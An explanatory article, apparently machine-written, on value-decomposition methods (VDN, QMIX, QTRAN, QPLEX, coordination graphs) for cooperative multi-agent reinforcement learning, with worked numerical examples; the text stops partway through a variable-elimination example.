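# Value decomposition for teams of learning agents, and its reliance on random actions by each agent

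## Teams that share one reward, and the size of their joint action space

Value decomposition is a family of reinforcement learning methods for teams of agents that act at the same time and share a single reward. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. A team could in principle learn the value of every combination of its members' actions, but the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of agents. Value-decomposition methods instead learn several small functions, usually one per agent or one per pair of agents, and combine them into an estimate for the team. The team still has to try combinations to learn about them. In nearly all the methods, agents explore by occasionally replacing their chosen actions with random ones, each independently of its teammates. Whether this is enough depends on the form of the team's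 value and on how the team picks its actions.

Many control problems have this structure. *Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Nardelli and colleagues, 2017) gives packet routing in networks and urban traffic control as examples. The test tasks in *Coordination Matters* (Cardei, Landers and Doryab, 2026) include a warehouse where robots carry shelves through shared aisles, and a foraging game where some food items need several agents to lift them at once.

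### The cooperative task

The usual model is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. As Amato (2026), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, defines it, the model has these parts:

- a state $s$, the true condition of the world at one time step;
- a set of actions for each agent, and the joint action $\mathbf{a} = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$, which is one action for every agent, taken at the same time step;
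- a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state after a joint action;
- a reward $R(s, \mathbf{a})$, one number for the whole team;
- an observation $o_i$ for each agent, often only a small part of the state;
- a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

The team aims to maximise the expected sum of discounted rewards. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps from now counts as 8.1.

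An agent may not observe the whole state, so it usually helps to remember past observations and actions, which together form its history. Choosing actions based on histories makes the problem very hard to solve exactly. Amato illustrates this by counting policies, which map histories to actions. If two agents each have two actions and two possible observations over four time steps, each agent can face 15 observation histories. Each therefore has $2^{15}$, or 32,768, possible deterministic policies, and the pair has about 1.07 billion.

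The problem becomes much simpler when every agent observes the full state. It is then a multi-agent Markov decision process, and any single-agent method can be used by treating the joint action as a single action. The remaining difficulty is the number of joint actions.

### Q-learning and random exploration for one agent

Q-learning is the method that nearly all value decomposition builds on. It estimates $Q(s, a)$, the expected discounted reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally from then on. An agent with correct values can act well by picking the action with the highest value, which is the greedy action. After each step, in which the agent takes $a$ in $s$, earns reward $r$ and arrives in $s'$, it computes a target $y$ and moves one entry of its table towards that target:

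$$y = r + \gamma \max_{b} Q(s',b), \qquad Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\,y$$

The temporal-difference target $y$ is the reward just earned plus the discounted value currently estimated for the best next action. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far the old estimate moves towards the target. If the old value is 5, the reward is 1, the best next value is 10 and $\gamma = 0.9$, the target is 10. With $\alpha = 0.1$ the new value is 5.5.

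The update uses the best next action even when the agent then does something else. This makes Q-learning an off-policy method, meaning it can learn the value of good behaviour from data that other behaviour produced. Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues (2000), in *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, illustrate the difference with a three-state problem. Without exploration, one action in the middle state has a value of 75.8 and the other 74.9. If half of all actions are exploratory, the values become 58.6 and 58.8, because the first action leads to a state where a random mistake loses a lot of reward. An on-policy method, which learns the value of what the agent really does, would then choose the second action. The maximum in Q-learning's update keeps the agent's own random moves from distorting the values it learns, but not a teammate's random moves,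 which affect the reward and the next state. This causes much of the trouble with exploration in teams.

An agent that always takes the greedy action may never discover that another one is better. The common remedy is ε-greedy exploration, in which the agent takes the greedy action with probability $1 - \varepsilon$ and otherwise picks uniformly at random among all its actions. With six actions and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the agent takes the greedy action about 91.7% of the time and each of the others about 1.7%.

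Watkins and Dayan (1992) proved in *Q-Learning* that the estimates converge to the optimal values with probability 1 if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. The proof also assumes bounded rewards, a separate table entry for each state-action pair, and learning rates that shrink neither too fast nor too slowly (their sum must be infinite and the sum of their squares finite). The agent may otherwise choose its actions in any way. Purely random behaviour satisfies the condition, and so does ε-greedy with a fixed $\varepsilon$, as long as the agent keeps returning to every state. Singh and colleagues show that $\varepsilon$ may also shrink, for example as $c$ divided by the number of visits to the state, with $c$ between 0 and 1. The agent then becomes greedy in the limit but still tries every action in every state infinitely often. The theorem puts no bound on how long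 convergence takes, which is the problem for teams.

Modern systems replace the table with a neural network, so the guarantee, which assumes a table, no longer holds. Two devices keep training reasonably stable. A replay buffer stores past steps, and training draws random batches from it, which avoids learning from runs of similar consecutive steps and lets each step be used several times. A target network, an older copy of the network that is updated only occasionally, supplies the values in the temporal-difference target. Where agents observe only part of the state, the network usually has recurrent layers that summarize the history.

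### One learner over joint actions, or one learner per agent

The most direct way to apply Q-learning to a team is to treat the team as one agent. This joint learner keeps a value for every joint action in every state. If the agents observe the full state, Q-learning's convergence theorem applies unchanged, because each joint action is one action of the single agent.

The trouble is size. Kok and Vlassis (2006), in *Collaborative Multiagent Reinforcement Learning by Payoff Propagation*, give the example of 7 agents with 6 actions each. A joint learner needs $6^7 = 279{,}936$ values per state. If each agent keeps a table of its own actions only, the team needs $7 \times 6 = 42$. The gap opens quickly as the team grows:

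| Agents (6 actions each) | Values per state, joint actions | Values per state, one table per agent |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36 | 12 |
| 3 | 216 | 18 |
| 5 | 7,776 | 30 |
| 7 | 279,936 | 42 |
| 10 | 60,466,176 | 60 |

The joint action space also grows when each agent has more actions to choose from. In the task-allocation testbed that Cardei and colleagues built, each free agent picks one of the open tasks, so the number of joint actions is the number of open tasks raised to the number of free agents. Their configuration with 9 agents and 25 tasks allows about 3.8 trillion joint actions when every agent is free and every task is open.

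Besides storing all those entries, the joint learner must find the maximum over them to act greedily or to compute a single temporal-difference target. It must also try the joint actions. If the 7-agent team explores as one agent would, with a single draw at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ for the whole team, it takes a particular non-greedy joint action on average once in 2.8 million visits to the state, whereas a lone agent with 6 actions would try each alternative about once in 60 visits. Under the fading schedule with $c = 0.5$, a million visits to one state include only about seven random draws to cover 279,936 joint actions, so the theorem still holds but is of no practical use.

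Kok and Vlassis add that the joint update requires agents to observe each other's actions and rewards, which they may not be able to do. If they can, they don't need a central controller. Each agent can keep its own copy of the full table and play its own part of the greedy joint action. To explore together without sending each other anything, all agents run the same random number generator from the same seed, so they draw the same random joint action.

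Independent learners are at the other extreme. Each agent runs ordinary Q-learning on its own actions and treats its teammates as part of the environment. Memory grows only linearly with the number of agents, and each agent can act on its own observations. The drawback is that each agent's environment changes as its teammates learn. Suppose robot 1 in a warehouse can either sort parcels, which earns the team 4 whatever robot 2 does, or lift a heavy crate, which earns 10 if robot 2 helps and 0 otherwise. While robot 2 helps 20% of the time, lifting is worth 2 on average, so robot 1 should sort. Once robot 2 has learned to help 90% of the time, lifting is worth 9, so robot 1 should lift, even though the rewards have not changed.

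Researchers call this the moving target problem, or non-stationarity. *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes the environment as no longer Markovian from a single agent's point of view, which removes the convergence guarantee. A replay buffer aggravates the problem. If half of robot 1's stored lifts date from the early period and half from the later one, their average value is 5.5, which was never correct. Foerster and colleagues argue that an independent learner can follow slowly changing teammates when it trains on fresh data, but that old experience keeps disrupting its learning. One fix they propose gives less weight to stored steps that the teammates' current policies would be unlikely to produce. The other adds an input that indicates how old a stored step is.

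Agents with correct individual values can still fail to coordinate. Amato describes a case where several joint actions are equally good. Suppose two agents earn 10 if both go left or both go right, and nothing otherwise. Each direction belongs to an optimal joint action, so each agent's table can list 10 for both. If each agent then breaks the tie at random, they choose different directions half the time.

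Independent learning works better in practice than these arguments suggest and remains a serious baseline. In the two-agent foraging game with full observation, Cardei and colleagues found that independent Q-learning reached a return of 0.994, compared with 0.984 for a method with a centralised critic, and made 65% fewer failed attempts to lift food. It did worse where agents had to divide up tasks. With 5 agents, 12 tasks and a penalty for picking a task that a teammate also wanted, its rate of such clashes was 0.233, compared with 0.124 for QMIX, a value-decomposition method, and 0.076 for a factorised deep Q-network.

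### Centralised training with decentralised execution

Most current methods fall between the two extremes and use centralised training with decentralised execution, in which learning uses everyone's information but each agent then acts on its own observations alone. Training usually takes place in a simulator, where the learning procedure has access to the joint action, all the observations and often the true state. Amato traces the idea to the planning literature on Dec-POMDPs and, before that, to the theory of team decisions from the 1950s. He notes that nobody has defined the term formally, and he uses it broadly to cover any information or coordination during learning that the agents lack when they act.

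The framework has spread well beyond robots and games. *Learning Who Talks to Whom* (2026), a paper on teams of language-model agents, describes the same two difficulties (the exponential number of joint actions and the changing environment) and presents centralised training as the answer to both.

In value decomposition, each agent has a utility, a function that scores its own actions. During training, a method such as QMIX combines the utilities into a team value, $Q_{tot}$, and fits it to the shared reward. At execution, each agent uses only its own utility. Flavin and Sen (2026), in *Revisiting Action Factorization for Complex Action Spaces*, point out that decomposition is useful even when one controller has all the information, because it makes the maximum over joint actions easy to compute. They apply the same methods to a single agent that makes several choices at once, such as where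 to aim and whether to fire.

Amato reports that, for methods that adjust a policy directly instead of learning values first, centralised and independent training are equivalent in theory under mild assumptions and often perform similarly. Amato also reports that giving these methods too much central information can hurt performance as teams grow.

### The choices a practitioner makes, in order

The designer of such a system first chooses the form of the team value. It can be a sum of utilities, a more flexible combination of them, or a sum of payoffs between pairs of agents in a coordination graph, whose edges connect agents that need to coordinate. More flexibility does not always help. Flavin and Sen compared 220 configurations and found that, in simple single-agent tasks, a flexible monotonic combination did no better than separate outputs on a shared network.

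The form of the decomposition largely determines how the team selects its joint action. If the team's value is a sum of each agent's utility, each agent can pick its own best action, and these choices together maximise the sum. With pairwise payoffs, separate choices may not maximise the total, because one agent's best action depends on what its neighbour does. The agents then have to compute the joint action together, usually by exchanging messages.

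Practitioners often treat exploration as a detail. The default is per-agent randomisation, in which each agent independently replaces its chosen action with a random one with probability $\varepsilon$. When a shared computation chooses the joint action, an agent that switches to a random action leaves its teammates playing actions that were best only in combination with the one it dropped.

The last choice is how to check the result, and total reward alone is a weak test. Cardei and colleagues compared pairs of methods on a task-allocation testbed where agents that lose a clash over a task must idle for a step. In 121 of 276 comparisons, the two methods' returns were within 1% of each other, but in 38 of those, agents were forced to idle at least twice as often under one method as under the other. Counting clashes alone would also mislead. In one of their warehouse settings, the method with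 almost no blocked movements delivered 0.12 shelves per episode, while a method with fourteen times as many blocked movements delivered 2.7.

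## Building a team value that each agent can maximise alone

Value decomposition restricts how the agents' utilities combine, so that each agent can find its own part of the best joint action and the team does not have to search over all joint actions.

### The individual-global-max property

Let $h_i$ be agent $i$'s history and $\mathbf{h} = (h_1, \dots, h_n)$ the histories of the whole team. The utilities $Q_1, \dots, Q_n$ satisfy individual-global-max, or IGM, for a team value $Q_{tot}$ if

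$$\arg\max_{\mathbf{a}} Q_{tot}(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) = \Big(\arg\max_{a_1} Q_1(h_1, a_1),\ \dots,\ \arg\max_{a_n} Q_n(h_n, a_n)\Big).$$

The left side is the greedy joint action, and the right side is what the agents play if each picks its own best action. Son, Kim and colleagues (2019) named this property in *QTRAN* and called a task factorisable if suitable utilities exist for every joint history.

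IGM constrains only which actions have the highest values. Baisero, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fixing Incomplete Value Function Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that a utility only ranks an agent's actions and need not predict any reward.

Some tasks are not factorisable, because an agent's utility can depend only on what that agent has seen. Suppose a signal light that only robot 1 can see determines whether robot 2 should turn left or right. Robot 2's history is the same in both cases, so its utility is highest for the same turn in both, which is wrong in one of them.

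Ties between the best joint actions are another obstacle. Baisero and colleagues define IGM over sets, so the combinations of individually best actions must be exactly the set of best joint actions. No pair of utilities meets this definition in the earlier game where two agents earn 10 for going the same way. If both agents value the two directions equally, the combinations include left-right, which earns nothing. If either agent values one direction more, the combinations leave out at least one of the best joint actions.

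### VDN: adding the utilities

The simplest team value with the IGM property is a sum. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, introduced it to deep reinforcement learning under the name VDN:

$$Q_{tot}(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} Q_i(h_i, a_i)$$

Each action appears in only one term, so maximising every term separately maximises the sum.

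The learner receives a reward for the team, not for each agent. It compares the sum of the agents' utilities with a target computed from the team's reward and passes the error back through the sum to every agent's network. Suppose two agents take actions with utilities 3 and 4, the team earns 1, and each agent's best utility at the next step is 5. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the target is $1 + 0.9 \times (5 + 5) = 10$, while the current sum is 7. If the utilities are stored in a table and the learning rate is 0.1, both rise by 0.3, even if only one agent's action earned the reward. The utilities separate the agents' contributions only over many steps, as the same action occurs alongside different actions by teammates.

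The sum also does not determine the level of each agent's utilities. If 5 is added to all of agent 1's utilities and subtracted from all of agent 2's, the team value and every agent's choice of action stay the same.

Sunehag and colleagues proposed VDN partly because learners that chose joint actions failed on fairly simple two-agent tasks. One agent would learn something useful while the other became "lazy", because its clumsy attempts lowered the team's reward. They give the example of a two-player football team in which the weaker player learns to stop shooting. VDN did much better than both the joint learner and independent learners on a set of two-player maze tasks where each agent saw only a small window around itself.

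A sum is best justified when the reward splits into one part per agent. The expected discounted reward then also splits exactly. Each part of that expectation may still depend on the full state and on everyone's actions, because what agent 2 does now can change the situation agent 1 meets later. VDN approximates each part with a function of that agent's own history.

A sum also cannot represent many simple payoffs. For two agents with actions A and B, any sum of utilities satisfies

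$$Q_{tot}(A,A) + Q_{tot}(B,B) = Q_{tot}(A,B) + Q_{tot}(B,A),$$

because each side adds up the same four utilities. A task in which B pays 1 if one agent plays it and 8 if both do breaks this rule, since $0 + 8$ is not $1 + 1$.

### QMIX: a mixing network with non-negative weights

Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2018), in *QMIX*, observed that IGM does not require a sum. The team value only has to be monotonic, which means that it never falls when any agent's utility rises:

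$$\frac{\partial Q_{tot}}{\partial Q_i} \ge 0 \quad \text{for every agent } i$$

QMIX builds this condition into a neural network. To compute the team value of one joint action, it proceeds as follows:

1. Each agent's network receives the agent's latest observation and its previous action. A recurrent layer combines them with a memory of earlier steps, and the network outputs one utility for each available action.
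2. The utility of the action each agent took goes into the mixing network, a small network that all the agents share during training.
3. Hypernetworks, which are networks that output the weights of another network, read the true state $s$ and generate the mixing network's weights. Each is a single linear layer followed by an absolute value, so no weight can be negative.
4. The mixing network combines the utilities $\mathbf{q} = (Q_1, \dots, Q_n)$ into the team value.

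With one hidden layer, the last step is

$$Q_{tot} = \mathbf{w}(s)^\top \sigma\big(W(s)\,\mathbf{q} + \mathbf{b}(s)\big) + c(s),$$

where $W(s)$ and $\mathbf{w}(s)$ are the weights, $\mathbf{b}(s)$ and $c(s)$ are biases (added constants), and $\sigma$ is a fixed function that never decreases. A rise in one utility passes only through non-negative weights and the function $\sigma$, so it cannot lower the result. The biases may be negative, because they shift the output without changing the direction in which it responds to a utility.

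The state enters through the hypernetworks so that the team value can depend on it in any way. If the mixing network instead took the state as an input alongside the utilities, its non-negative weights would force the team value to rise with every state variable, even the enemy's health.

A small example shows what the mixing network adds to a sum. Two agents each have actions A and B, with a utility of 0 for A and 1 for B. The mixing network has two hidden units with $\sigma(x) = \max(0, x)$. All the first-layer weights are 1, and the second unit has a bias of −1. The output weights are 1 and 6, and the final bias is 0:

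$$Q_{tot} = 1 \cdot \max(0,\ Q_1 + Q_2) + 6 \cdot \max(0,\ Q_1 + Q_2 - 1)$$

| Joint action | $Q_1 + Q_2$ | First unit | Second unit | $Q_{tot}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A, B or B, A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B, B | 2 | 2 | 1 | 8 |

No sum of the agents' utilities can produce these payoffs. In a different state, the hypernetworks could set both output weights to 0 and the final bias to 7. Every joint action would then be worth 7, with the utilities unchanged.

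### Why separate maximisation is exact

Replacing agent 1's part of any joint action with its highest-utility action raises agent 1's utility or leaves it unchanged, so a monotonic team value cannot fall. The same holds for each of the other agents in turn. After $n$ replacements every agent plays its own best action, and the team value is at least as high as at the start. Since the starting point was arbitrary, no joint action has a higher value than this one. Others may tie with it, as they do when every joint action is worth 7, but by the team's own estimates they are no better.

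With $n$ agents and $k$ actions each, the team therefore compares $n \cdot k$ utilities instead of the $k^n$ team values that enumeration would need. The saving is largest in training, because every stored step in a batch needs its own maximum. For seven agents with six actions each, a batch of 32 steps requires 1,344 utilities and one pass through the mixing network per step, instead of almost nine million team values.

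QMIX trains all its networks together by minimising the squared temporal-difference error over a batch of $b$ stored steps:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_{j=1}^{b} \big(y_j - Q_{tot}(\mathbf{h}_j, \mathbf{a}_j, s_j; \theta)\big)^2, \qquad y_j = r_j + \gamma \max_{\mathbf{a}'} Q_{tot}(\mathbf{h}'_j, \mathbf{a}', s'_j; \theta^-)$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the parameters of the agent networks and hypernetworks, $\theta^-$ the older copy of them used in the target network, and a prime marks the next time step. Without the older copy, each update would also change the target that the networks are trained to match.

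The error is multiplied by $\partial Q_{tot}/\partial Q_i$ before it reaches agent $i$'s network, so the mixing weights also divide the credit among the agents. In the example above, when both agents play B, a small rise in either utility raises the team value by seven times as much, so both agents receive a strong correction. In the state where every joint action is worth 7, the derivative is 0, so the agents' networks learn nothing from the step. VDN always divides the error equally.

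After training, the designer can discard the mixing network and the hypernetworks, so the team does not need the true state when it acts.

### The two-step game, and combat in StarCraft II

Rashid and colleagues built a small game to show that the form of the team value can change what a team does. In the first step, only agent 1's action matters. Action A leads to state 2A, where every joint action gives a reward of 7. Action B leads to state 2B, which has the payoffs 0, 1, 1 and 8 from the example above. The best plan is for agent 1 to choose B and then for both agents to choose B, for a reward of 8.

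They trained both methods for 5,000 episodes on data that covered every joint action, so only the form of the value could hold a method back. The discount factor was 0.99. The learned team values were:

| | State 1, agent 1 plays A | State 1, agent 1 plays B | State 2A | 2B: A, A | 2B: A, B | 2B: B, A | 2B: B, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct value | 6.93 | 7.92 | 7 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
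| VDN | 6.94 | 6.35 | about 7 | −1.87 | 2.31 | 2.33 | 6.51 |
| QMIX | 6.93 | 7.92 | 7.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 8.00 |

VDN's errors are close to those of the least-squares fit of a sum to 0, 1, 1 and 8, which gives −1.5, 2.5, 2.5 and 6.5. VDN still ranks B, B first in state 2B, so it would play that state perfectly. But it values the state at about 6.5, less than the certain 7 in state 2A, so agent 1 chooses A and the team earns 7 instead of 8. The temporal-difference target passes the error in state 2B back to the earlier state, where it leads to the wrong choice.

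The harder tests were battles in StarCraft II, a strategy game, in which each agent controlled one unit and saw only its surroundings. On six maps, independent Q-learning never learned to win consistently, VDN did better, and QMIX was strongest overall. QMIX's lead over VDN was largest on two maps with mixed unit types, where VDN did worse than a simple script that attacks the nearest enemy. On one mixed map, QMIX's melee units learned to block the enemy's melee units while their long-range teammates fired from safety.

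Rashid and colleagues also tested QMIX with parts removed. Without the state, it did about as well as VDN or slightly better. On a map with one unit type, a plain weighted sum was sometimes enough, but the mixed maps needed both the state and the non-linear mixing. Much of QMIX's advantage over VDN may therefore come from the extra information in training, as well as from the wider class of values.

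### What a monotonic value cannot represent

A monotonic value requires each agent to have one ranking of its actions that holds whatever its teammates do. If action B is better than action A for agent 1 when agent 2 plays A, then B must be at least as good when agent 2 plays B. QMIX therefore cannot exactly represent tasks where the ranking of one agent's actions depends on a partner's action at the same time step.

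A matching game is the smallest example of a team value that no monotonic combination of the agents' utilities can represent. Two agents each choose left or right, and the team earns 10 if both go left, 8 if both go right, and 0 if they differ, so agent 1's best action depends on agent 2's. If agent 1's utility for left is at least as high as its utility for right, monotonicity requires agent 1 going left and agent 2 going right to be worth at least as much as both going right, but 0 is less than 8. If agent 1's utility for right is at least as high, agent 1 going right and agent 2 going left must be worth at least as much as both going left, but 0 is less than 10.

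The closest fits, when all four joint actions count equally, are:

| Joint action | Payoff | Best sum (VDN) | Best monotonic value (QMIX) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, left | 10 | 5.5 | 10 |
| Left, right | 0 | 4.5 | 2.67 |
| Right, left | 0 | 4.5 | 2.67 |
| Right, right | 8 | 3.5 | 2.67 |

Both fits rank left-left highest, so both teams would choose correctly here. But the sum values the game at 5.5, so a team using it would choose a certain payoff of 6 over playing the game. The monotonic fit here is exact for the best joint action and spreads its errors over the rest. With other payoffs, or with data that contains some joint actions far more often than others, the closest monotonic value can rank the wrong joint action highest.

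Errors of this kind can also compound, because each target uses the estimated value of the next state. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020) tested this in *QPLEX* with a two-state problem where two agents had two actions each and only one joint action gave a reward. When VDN and QMIX were trained on evenly spread data, the values they learned grew without limit.

The restriction covers only simultaneous choices. If agent 2 moves first and agent 1 sees the move, the move becomes part of agent 1's history, and agent 1's ranking can depend on it. A designer can test whether a task meets the restriction by asking whether any agent would change its choice if it knew what a teammate was about to do at the same moment. Robots that divide up separate shelves often would not, but two robots that meet in a narrow aisle would.

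One remedy is to add payoffs for pairs of agents, but then each agent can no longer maximise alone. QTRAN and QPLEX keep that ability and change how the agents' utilities relate to the team value.

### QTRAN: a free team value and a sum that tracks it

QTRAN learns two team values. The first, $Q_{jt}$, is a network over joint actions with no restriction on how they interact. The second is a plain sum of utilities, which the agents use to choose their actions. A third network learns an offset $V_{jt}(\mathbf{h})$, which makes up for the agents' limited observations. Let $\bar{\mathbf{a}}$ be the joint action in which every agent plays its own best action. QTRAN aims for

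$$\sum_i Q_i(h_i, a_i) + V_{jt}(\mathbf{h}) - Q_{jt}(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) \;\begin{cases} = 0 & \text{if } \mathbf{a} = \bar{\mathbf{a}} \\ \ge 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The sum plus the offset must equal the value of the agents' own choice, $\bar{\mathbf{a}}$. For every other joint action, it must be at least that action's value. These conditions make $\bar{\mathbf{a}}$ the best joint action. The value of any other joint action is at most its sum plus the offset, which is at most the sum for $\bar{\mathbf{a}}$ plus the offset, which equals the value of $\bar{\mathbf{a}}$.

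The matching game fits this scheme. If each agent has a utility of 5 for left and 4 for right, and the offset is 0, the sums are 10 for left-left, 9 for each mismatch and 8 for right-right. The left-left sum equals the true payoff, and the other sums are no lower than theirs.

Training uses one loss for each requirement. The first fits $Q_{jt}$ to the temporal-difference target, the second penalises any gap at $\bar{\mathbf{a}}$, and the third penalises underestimates at other joint actions. The QTRAN-alt variant tightens the third because Son and colleagues found that loose overestimates made learning slow and unstable.

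In a hunting game where predators earn 1 for catching prey together and are penalised if one catches it alone, QTRAN's lead over VDN and QMIX widened as the penalty grew. With four predators and the larger penalties, VDN and QMIX teams learned to run away from the prey. At the highest penalty the basic version of QTRAN also failed, and only QTRAN-alt kept improving.

QTRAN's guarantee holds only if its conditions do, but the method merely penalises violations of them. Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020), in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, note that solving the problem exactly would involve every joint action, which takes too much computation to be practical, and that the penalties are hard to optimise in complex tasks. Wang and colleagues likewise found that QTRAN solved their small matrix games but came last among the methods they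 compared on 17 StarCraft II tasks. Amato adds that QTRAN's proof shows only that the conditions imply IGM, not that the method can represent every value with that property.

### QPLEX: weights that depend on the joint action

QPLEX builds IGM into the network itself, as QMIX does, but without monotonicity. It splits the utility of each action into a value, $V_i(h_i)$, which is the agent's highest utility for any action, and an advantage, $A_i(h_i, a_i)$, which is what remains after subtracting that value. The advantage is 0 for the agent's best action and negative for any worse one. Leaving out a step that rescales each agent's values using central information, the team value is

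$$Q_{tot}(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) = \sum_i V_i(h_i) + \sum_i \lambda_i(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a})\, A_i(h_i, a_i), \qquad \lambda_i(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) > 0.$$

The second sum is 0 if every agent plays its best action and negative if any agent plays a worse one, whatever the weights. The greedy joint action therefore always combines the agents' own best actions. The weights may depend on the whole joint action, so how much a deviation lowers the team value can vary with what the teammates do.

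With the same utilities in the matching game, 5 for left and 4 for right, the first sum is $5 + 5 = 10$, and going right has an advantage of $4 - 5 = -1$. If one agent goes right alone, a weight of 10 on that agent gives $10 - 10 = 0$. If both go right, weights of 1 give $10 - 1 - 1 = 8$, so all four payoffs are exact.

Wang and colleagues proved that, with sufficiently flexible weights, QPLEX can represent every team value that satisfies IGM, though this does not guarantee that learning finds the right one. On the 17 StarCraft II tasks, its median win rate averaged at least 10 percentage points above the other methods'. Amato's 2026 introduction lists it among the best current methods for centralised training with decentralised execution.

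QPLEX needs a more complicated network, which computes its weights with attention, a mechanism that learns which inputs to emphasise. In a matrix game, a larger attention module learned faster, but Wang and colleagues kept it small for StarCraft II because complex networks are harder to train. Implementations also tend to compute the weights from the state alone, without the agents' histories. Amato explains that this version can no longer represent every value with the IGM property when agents see only part of the state.

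Baisero and colleagues argue that most of QPLEX's machinery is unnecessary. They show that a single positive weight per joint action is enough:

$$Q_{tot}(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) = b(\mathbf{h}) + w(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) \sum_i A_i(h_i, a_i), \qquad w(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) > 0$$

The matching game then needs $b = 10$, with a weight of 10 for a mismatch and 1 for right-right. The QFIX methods add such a weight to VDN or QMIX through a small extra network. On a newer StarCraft II benchmark and a cooperative cooking game, QFIX matched or beat QPLEX and learned more stably, while using smaller mixing networks.

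### QMIX in papers from 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use QMIX, both to train agents and as a standard point of comparison. Bin Mohaya and Seiler (2026), in *Partial Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe Multi-Agent Control*, use it to train simulated cars to merge onto a highway. Each car attends only to the recent movements of the car ahead and the nearest car on the other merging road. They keep QMIX's mixing and loss but change the agents' networks and the reward. In their simulations, these cars did better on safety, speed and reward than cars driven by the other algorithms tested. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2025), a survey, recommends QMIX for traffic signals, robot teams and groups of drones because agents can act on their own observations, but this does not establish that the team value in those tasks is monotonic.

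QMIX has become an easier baseline to beat. *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2025) found it mediocre on most cooperative tasks. It failed completely in the warehouse game and on many foraging tasks, but earned the highest rewards of all the methods in PettingZoo, a collection of multi-agent games. QPLEX generally did better and was among the four most consistent methods. Cardei and colleagues still include VDN, QMIX and QTRAN in their 2026 comparison.

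Papers that use QMIX as a baseline do not always run the same code. *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses VDN and QMIX from PyMARL, the code library that Rashid and colleagues released. *Retaining Suboptimal Actions to Follow Shifting Optima in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses PyMARL2, a later library whose improvements include larger batches, a different optimiser and targets that use several steps of reward. These changes are separate from the form of the team value, so win rates from different papers are weak evidence of which decomposition is better.

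*Beyond Monotonicity* (Hu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) poses a more basic challenge. It removes the non-negativity constraint from QMIX, so nothing in the network enforces IGM. When the agents mostly played greedily during training, the unconstrained version reliably found the best joint action in matrix games and outperformed monotonic methods on larger benchmarks. Hu, Cui and colleagues explain this by claiming that solutions that fit the payoffs perfectly but violate IGM are unstable saddle points, which learning escapes, but this cannot be right as stated. Their loss is a weighted sum of squares, so any perfect fit has a loss of zero, the lowest possible, and a minimum cannot be a saddle point. The experiments still suggest that a hard constraint may matter less in practice than the theory of IGM implies, but why the unconstrained version works remains unexplained.

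## Choosing the joint action by message passing between agents

No monotonic combination of the agents' utilities fits all four payoffs in the matching game, but a table with one entry per pair of actions does. A coordination graph extends this to larger teams by using many small tables, each covering two agents, but the agents then have to compute the greedy joint action together.

### The coordination graph and its payoff functions

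A coordination graph has one node per agent and an edge wherever two agents' actions affect a shared payoff. Each edge $(i,j)$ in the edge set $E$ carries a payoff function $f_{ij}$, which scores every pair of actions the two agents can take. The team value adds these payoffs to the agents' utilities:

$$Q_{tot}(s, \mathbf{a}) = \sum_{i} f_i(s, a_i) + \sum_{(i,j) \in E} f_{ij}(s, a_i, a_j)$$

This is VDN if the graph has no edges, and one edge is enough to represent the matching game exactly. Ten agents with six actions each have about 60 million joint actions, but the graph needs only 360 payoff entries per state if the agents form a ring and 1,620 if every pair shares an edge.

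In *Coordinated Reinforcement Learning*, Guestrin, Lagoudakis and Parr give the example of a section manager in a warehouse. Her results depend on her stock, the products she orders and the prices the sales manager sets. The customer support team has no direct effect on her results, but it may affect what the sales manager does, and the agents have to account for such indirect effects when they choose actions.

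Sums of pairwise payoffs cannot represent every team payoff. Suppose three robots earn 1 if all of them lift a crate together and 0 otherwise. In any sum of pairwise payoffs, the value when all three lift equals the sum of the three values when exactly two lift, minus the sum of the three values when exactly one lifts, plus the value when none lift. All of those values are 0 here, so the pairwise sum gives 0 instead of 1. Kok and Vlassis describe a way around this by adding an artificial agent whose actions each stand for a combination of the three robots' actions. The number of these actions grows exponentially with the number of agents covered.

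### Variable elimination on four agents

Variable elimination finds the greedy joint action exactly by removing one agent at a time. Guestrin, Koller and Parr, in *Multiagent Planning with Factored MDPs*, explain it with a team value for four agents:

$$Q_{tot} = Q_1(a_1,a_2) + Q_2(a_2,a_4) + Q_3(a_1,a_3) + Q_4(a_3,a_4)$$

Here $Q_1$ to $Q_4$ are payoff functions for pairs of agents, not utilities. The graph is a ring in which agent 1 is linked to agents 2 and 3, and agent 4 is linked to the same two. Let each agent have actions A and B, with these invented payoffs:

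| Pair of actions | $Q_1(a_1,a_2)$ | $Q_2(a_2,a_4)$ | $Q_3(a_1,a_3)$ | $Q_4(a_3,a_4)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, A | 4 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| A, B | 0 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| B, A | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| B, B | 3 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

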